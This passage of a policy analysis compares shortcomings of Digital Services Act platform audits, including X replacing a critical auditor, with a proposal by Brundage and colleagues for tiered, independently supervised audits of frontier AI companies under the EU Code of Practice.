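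Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, explains why this is not very reassuring. He read most of the first reports and found that the auditors mainly checked whether a platform had followed a procedure for assessing risks. They seldom asked whether the assessment was right. His other criticisms include:

- EY did not assess 14 provisions for Facebook, because the Commission was investigating the company and might hold evidence that EY had not seen.
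- EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law, so EY often measured Facebook against Facebook's own definitions.
- The reports describe little hands-on testing. To check one duty, EY inspected a single submission through Facebook's reporting tool.
- EY, KPMG and Deloitte expressed no opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms.

Auditors also interpret the same duty differently. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on the disclosure of influencer advertising. All eight passed, although the auditors disagreed about what the duty meant and varied in how thoroughly they checked compliance.

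The same could happen under the Code, where providers set their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk. An evaluator could measure a model against those criteria without asking whether they were too lax. The gap during investigations would be worse, because models under investigation most need outside testing. The AI Office could say in guidance that an open investigation is no reason to stop testing.

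### How X replaced its auditor

FTI Consulting was stricter with X. It gave its conclusions even though the Commission was already investigating X, and found that X had failed to assess how its recommendation system, advertising and content moderation affected systemic risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on those duties, partly because the Commission might interpret the law differently.

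X then hired another firm, BDO, for the second audit. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission is investigating, and BDO followed that advice. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and audit law elsewhere requires rotation. But the case shows how easily a client can replace a critical auditor without breaking any independence rule. EU law on financial audits might not have covered this case either. The regulation requires authorities to share the reasons when an auditor is dismissed or resigns during an engagement, but a platform can let a yearly contract end instead. The AI Office should ask for an explanation whenever a provider does not rehire an evaluator that has just written a harsh report.

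### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues want to build an audit profession for the most advanced AI companies. Auditors would get secure access to confidential information, check the company's safety and security claims, and examine the whole company as well as its models. Several co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably gain business from the plan.

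The proposal sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels", according to how confident readers can be in the result.

| Level | Typical length | What the audit could detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months | Carelessness and cherry-picked results in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
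| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

Level 1 was already achievable in January 2026. Level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only with heavy investment. The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

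A 20-business-day evaluation under the Code would usually be at level 1. METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic, which drew on internal data and staff interviews, was closer to level 2. Labels like these would be useful in a Model Report, because "an independent evaluator found no serious problem" could describe either assessment.

Brundage and colleagues propose more lenient rules on shareholding than some evaluators set for themselves. The lead auditor may not hold a direct stake in the audited company, but other team members may keep their shares if they disclose them. This is because many experts own shares in AI companies, and excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. Former employees could also do narrow technical work without leading the audit.

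This is reasonable for someone who maintains the testing software, but harder to defend for a specialist whose judgement decides the result, whatever her title. If the only biologist on the team owns €500,000 of the provider's shares, a lead auditor without a biology background may be unable to tell whether she is judging the model too leniently.

The proposal calls for a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, whose standards would need government approval. It would inspect audits, sometimes by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. To limit the influence of any one country or industry, several governments could appoint board members, and many members would come from outside both AI and auditing.

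Brundage and colleagues borrow inspections and professional duties from financial auditing, but they treat its client-pays model as a weakness to be phased out. From level 3 upwards, they require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. For all audits, they want progress towards alternatives, such as pooled funding, by the end of 2026.

### Auditing without a settled standard

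A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with published accounting rules, but an AI evaluator often has no comparable rules to apply. If an evaluator spends six days trying to get past a model's refusals and fails, no rule establishes whether six days was enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI has no audit criteria that are both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed.

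The best argument against an audit regime for model evaluations is that it could make evaluators too cautious. Audit reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA) suggest that when the law is vague, auditors check paperwork because it is easy to check and the conclusions are easy to defend. Evaluators who feared an inspector might similarly run familiar question sets instead of trying an unusual attack that could fail. The word "audit" may also mislead the public. Many people think a financial audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise only reasonable assurance. A "passed" AI audit would invite the same mistake, with weaker evidence behind it.

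Much of audit law concerns auditors' conduct, which an inspector can judge without knowing the best way to test a model. If an evaluator promised ten days of red-teaming in its plan, logged only three, and did not mention the change in its report, an inspector could object without deciding whether ten days would have been enough. The inspector could also compare the draft and final reports to see whether findings disappeared after the provider commented. Whether the tests measured the right thing is a scientific question, which other researchers are better placed to answer by trying different methods on the same model.

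The AI Office has no express power under the Code to inspect evaluators, because the Code binds only signatories. The Office could ask signatories to include a clause in their contracts with evaluators that lets it see the evaluators' files. If there were 20 evaluators and the Office inspected each every three years, it would do about seven inspections a year, which seems manageable even for a small team.

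The EU regulation on financial audits bars public authorities from interfering with the content of audit reports. If the AI Office copies the regulation, it should accept the same limit, because evaluators may otherwise start writing for the Office instead of the provider. The regulation also requires inspectors to have left the firm they inspect at least three years earlier. In AI, a one-year gap is more realistic while experts are so scarce.

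Supervision of evaluators' conduct could begin with the next round of Model Reports. Formal pass-or-fail opinions should wait until evaluation methods are more settled. Until then, an evaluator should report what it tried, how long it spent and what it could not rule out.
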